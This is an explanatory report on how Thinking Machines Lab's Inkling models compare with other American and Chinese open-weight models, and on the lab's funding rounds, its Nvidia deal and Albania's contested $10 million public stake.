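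Before Inkling, the main American choices were OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3. An Interconnects essay on Podrocket said that an American model with reasonable scores and a truly permissive license is widely adopted. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, after restricting how people could use earlier versions. The essay predicted that Thinking Machines would join in, and warned that developers who waited too long would miss their chance.

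Nemotron is more open than Inkling because Nvidia releases much of its training data as well as the weights. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to support open models. If a few large AI companies dominate the market, they can design their own chips and buy fewer of Nvidia's. But the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, and Lambert expected its generous funding for open models to end. Nvidia still announced Nemotron 4 Super on December 1, for release in early 2027.

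Competition among American developers increased in the fall. The startup Reflection AI introduced Beam in October, and on December 1 Amazon (2026) released Ergo, which has about a trillion parameters. Amazon compared it with other open-weight models, including Meta's Muse Spark Open. The table's figures are percentages. The last column shows results on Amazon's own test, which uses tasks from its businesses that were kept out of Ergo's training.

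| Model | Country | DeepSWE (coding) | AutomationBench-AA (office tasks) | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 77.9 | 73.3 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | US | 74.2 | 70.0 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 69.5 | 62.2 | 5.7 | 44.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small | US | 67.3 | 45.6 | 2.9 | 51.3 |
| Muse Spark Open | US | 56.6 | 49.7 | 1.0 | 28.1 |
| Beam | US | 42.0 | 48.5 | 1.0 | 26.4 |

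Amazon ran most of these tests itself and chose which ones to publish. But the office-task scores come from an independent leaderboard, and they also place Ergo close to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Inkling 2 Small was the second-best American model on three of the four tests but came last on office tasks.

### Whether the later Inkling models narrowed the gap

On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, the original Inkling was 20 points behind GLM-5.3, while Inkling 2 Small was only one point behind. In Amazon's tests, Inkling 2 Small was also close to GLM-5.3 on coding, but not on office work.

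Moonshot AI stayed well ahead. Artificial Analysis's index placed its Kimi K3.1 Pro 15 points above Inkling 2 Small. In July, Kimi K3 had led the original Inkling by 16 points, but on an older version of the index that separated models less sharply, so the 15-point lead probably reflects a smaller difference in ability. Moonshot had promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by November 4, the day before Inkling 2 Small came out, and Amazon listed both models as open-weight in December. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, five times as many as Inkling 2 Small, so it costs far more to host.

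Lambert measures the gap in time instead. For each open-weight model, he looks up when a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic first reached a similar score. By this measure, the best Chinese open-weight models have usually been four to six months behind and the best American ones eight to nine. In a conversation with Brand (Lambert, 2026, in *Podcast #21*), he placed Inkling 2 Small closer to the usual American lag. He put Ergo six months behind, making it the first American open-weight model within the Chinese range.

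Ergo's license is less generous than Inkling's because it includes revenue-sharing terms. Brand doubted that the income would matter to a company of Amazon's size and thought the legal work would put customers off.

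## How the lab is financed, and Albania's $10 million stake

Investors put about $2 billion into Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, valuing it at $12 billion. By November 2026 the lab was reportedly close to raising another $5 billion at more than three times that valuation. Albania, Murati's native country, set aside about $10 million of public money for a stake in the 2025 round. At that round's valuation, $10 million would buy less than 0.1% of the company.

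### From the seed round to the talks of 2026

Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported in June that the 2025 round valued the company at $10 billion before the investment. The lab gave a figure of $12 billion in July. The two figures agree because the second includes the $2 billion that investors had just paid in. An investor's share is the investment divided by the higher figure, so the whole round bought about a sixth of the company.

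The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. DealStreetAsia's *No revenue, no product but AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12b* lists the rival chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, the venture firm Accel, the trading firm Jane Street, ServiceNow and Cisco among the other investors.

The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars* described the lab's attempt in late 2025 to raise up to $5 billion at a valuation of at least $50 billion. The lab doesn't appear to have completed that round. In September 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported new talks at a lower valuation, at least $40 billion before the investment, with Accel likely to lead.

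Reports of the new round's size varied. The Information first reported at least $1 billion. On September 6, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) cited a later figure from The Information of $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. On November 9, the Albanian report *Shqiptarja Mira Murati po ndërton një gjigant të AI* (InfoShqip, 2026) said the lab expected to close a $5 billion round that week. No public confirmation seems to have followed by early December.

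| Date | Amount | Valuation before the investment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to July 2025 | About $2 billion | $10 billion | Completed |
| Late 2025 | Up to $5 billion | At least $50 billion (basis unclear) | Apparently not completed |
| March 2026 | Undisclosed, from Nvidia | Undisclosed | Announced |
| September 2026 | $1 billion or more, later $5–6 billion | At least $40 billion | In talks |
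| November 2026 | $5 billion | $40 billion | Close to completion, unconfirmed |

By the September talks, the lab had revenue, mainly from customizing models for businesses. PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation* put it at a few hundred million dollars a year or more. If it was $300 million, the $40 billion valuation under discussion was about 133 times annual revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect very fast growth.

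### Nvidia as investor and supplier

On March 10, 2026, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that it would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin AI systems, starting in early 2027. The two companies also agreed to design training and serving systems for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia made what the companies called a "significant investment" in the lab. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) reported that both companies declined to disclose the size of the stake.

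A gigawatt is roughly the power that 750,000 homes use, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026). The 60 racks that could have pretrained Inkling in a month would draw about 8 megawatts, at roughly 130 kilowatts each, so the new systems would use more than 100 times as much power. Axios took the deal as a sign that Murati wants to compete with the largest labs rather than only sell tools for other companies' models.

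Data centers on this scale cost tens of billions of dollars, many times what the lab has raised. The lab will presumably rent the capacity or pay for it over several years, which helps explain why it went back to investors within months.

Nvidia will probably get some of its money back as payment for chips. If it puts $2.5 billion into the new round and the lab spends it on Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia gets both shares and sales. It can therefore afford to pay more for the shares than an investor who gets only the shares, so a price that depended on Nvidia would be weaker evidence of the lab's value. Accel's reported role as lead investor makes this less of a problem, since the lead investor usually negotiates the price and Accel sells no chips.

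### How Albania came to invest

Prime Minister Edi Rama announced on April 15, 2025 that Albania would help finance the company. The Recursive's *Albanian Government Invests in AI Startup Led by Former OpenAI CTO* reports that the idea was his. Rama said he had asked Murati whether Albania could join, and Atlantiku's *Albania to Finance Mira Murati’s OpenAI Rival With $10 Million* quotes him as saying, "She said absolutely."

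The government had to change the 2025 budget to pay for the stake. Because a national election was due on May 11, the finance ministry asked the Central Election Commission whether the electoral code allowed such a change during the campaign. The commission's answer doesn't seem to be public.

On April 29, twelve days before the vote, the Council of Ministers changed the budget by normative act, a decree that takes effect as law immediately and that parliament votes on afterward. The act, Këshilli i Ministrave's *Akt normativ Nr. 3, datë 29.4.2025* (2025), gives 1 billion lek to the Ministry of Economy, Culture and Innovation, which was to pass the money to the Albanian Investment Corporation so that the corporation could represent the government as an investor in Thinking Machines Lab.

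The state set up the corporation under a 2019 law, and the economy ministry is its only shareholder. On June 3, Finance Minister Petrit Malaj told parliament's economy and finance committee that the corporation would transfer the money, monitor the investment and report on it, and keep part of any return. A2 CNN's *Ahead of the 2025 budget amendment, Minister Malaj presents the normative act* (2025) prints the speech, in which Malaj twice called Thinking Machines Lab "Machine Thinking Lab".

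Malaj said the money came from selling assets the state had confiscated. This extra revenue matched the extra spending, so the planned deficit stayed at about 68 billion lek. But the government could have used the same revenue to borrow less or to pay for something else.

The committee approved the proposal in June, according to Western Balkans Info Hub's *Albania to Invest €10 Million in AI Startup Thinking Machines Lab*. Parliament then voted on the act less than a week before June 13, according to A2 CNN's *The state budget changes again* (2025). On June 11, the government had already issued another budget decree, Këshilli i Ministrave's *Akt normativ* (2025), which repeats the clause on Thinking Machines Lab word for word.

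### What the officials hoped for

Malaj's main argument was that the stake could make money. He told the committee that the lab had secured $1.7 billion of its $2 billion target, and that he expected a valuation of $10 billion, which could later exceed $50 billion. He said an early investor would profit if the company went public or a larger one, such as Apple or Amazon, bought it. Rama described the stake as part of a broader policy, saying the state should enter businesses and benefit from them as well as help finance them.

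In its report on the investment, quoted by The Recursive, the government also said the stake would bring in other investors and show that Albania takes part seriously in developing AI. Malaj presented Murati as a model for young Albanian entrepreneurs.

The financial forecast has held up fairly well so far. Investors were discussing a $40 billion valuation within a year and a half, though the lab apparently failed to get the $50 billion valuation it wanted in late 2025. The stake's effect on Albania's reputation is much harder to measure, and the government set no target for it.

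### How much $10 million buys

At the 2025 valuation, the calculation is

$10 million / $12 billion ≈ 0.083 percent

Albania's $10 million would be half a percent of the round, too little for Albania to expect any influence over the company. The published budget documents authorize the payment but don't show whether the corporation bought shares, how many it got, or on what terms.

The $10 million figure is a round number. Malaj equated 1 billion lek with $10 million, while The Recursive gives €8.8 million, apparently by converting the $10 million. Albanian Times' *Albanian Parliament approves 2025 state budget* used a rate of about 100 lek to the euro, which makes 1 billion lek nearly €10 million, or about $11 million. If the corporation invested the full 1 billion lek, its stake would be slightly over 0.09 percent.

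At a valuation of $40 billion, a stake of 0.083 percent would be worth about $33 million. That is an upper estimate, because the lab has issued shares to Nvidia since Albania's $10 million purchase and has probably issued more to its staff. If those shares made up a tenth of the company, Albania's stake would fall to 0.075 percent, worth $30 million. A new $5 billion round would reduce the percentage again, by a ninth, but wouldn't lower the stake's value, since the company would have the new money. The corporation can't realize any gain until it can sell the stake.

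The class of shares matters most if the company does badly. Venture investors usually get preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before holders of ordinary shares receive anything. If the lab sold for only $1 billion, and the 2025 investors had first claim on the proceeds for their $2 billion, Albania would recover half of its $10 million with preferred shares and nothing with ordinary ones.

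The investment took about 0.12 percent of Albania's total spending for 2025, which was 826 billion lek in the amended budget. But it took 74 percent of the 1.35 billion lek for that year's "Support for innovation and technology" program, which the government used to fund it. The stake was also equal to two-thirds of the education ministry's 1.49 billion lek for science.

### The objections to the investment

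ALTAX's *Budget changes in 2025 through Normative Acts*, an Albanian public finance analysis written after the October budget revision, called the payment a "flagrant example of lack of transparency and accountability". It objected that parliament had not approved an investment decision and that the government had bypassed the laws on commercial companies, strategic investments and public procurement. It also argued that high-tech projects require detailed feasibility studies, and that paying through a state corporation weakens oversight and invites favoritism.

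The objection about parliament is partly right. Parliament approved the money as a budget line about six weeks after the government had allocated it. The act includes no share price, conditions or plan for selling the stake, so the vote gave members little chance to judge the investment itself.

ALTAX is less convincing on procurement, because a tender compares suppliers of the same thing and only the lab could issue new shares in itself. The government could still have published an independent valuation or compared the stake with other ways to support technology. Malaj told the committee that the economy ministry and the corporation had assessed the expected benefits and confirmed them in letters to his ministry. Those assessments don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how the two bodies weighed the risk of losing the money.

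Malaj said the government used a decree because time was short. By his account, the economy ministry submitted its request on April 29, the same day the money was due and the government made its decision. The lab was raising money from many investors and had little reason to wait for Albania's parliament. But Rama had announced the plan two weeks earlier, so the government had some time to publish its reasoning before it acted.

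Malaj spoke months before ALTAX published its criticism, and the government doesn't seem to have replied since. The national audit office's report on the corporation, KLSH's *Raport perfundimtar auditimi i ushtruar ne Koorporaten e Investimeve Shqiptare* (2025), doesn't cover the investment, which came ten months after the audit period of October 2019 to June 2024. The next audit could establish what the corporation bought.

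### Albania after Inkling's release

Albanian media treated Inkling mainly as a success for Murati. The day after the release, Gazeta Shqip ran *Mira Murati rikthehet fuqishëm, modeli i saj i parë sfidon* in its lifestyle section, with a headline announcing her strong return. The article also reported, citing the Financial Times, that the model relied on Chinese technology. The government doesn't appear to have commented on what Inkling meant for the stake or published a new valuation.

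It's unclear whether Inkling raised the value of Albania's stake. Talks at a $40 billion valuation became public less than two months after the model came out, but the lab had already sought a valuation of at least $50 billion in late 2025, when its only product was Tinker. Inkling, the lab's growing revenue and its agreement with Nvidia may all have helped persuade investors that the lab could train large models.

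There is also no public sign that Albania received anything besides a financial interest. Malaj said the connection could lead to knowledge transfer, pilot projects in Albania, educational programs and support for local startups. The budget act provides for none of these, and no cooperation agreement between the lab and the state seems to have appeared since. Albanian companies and universities can download Inkling for free, but they could have done so without the investment.
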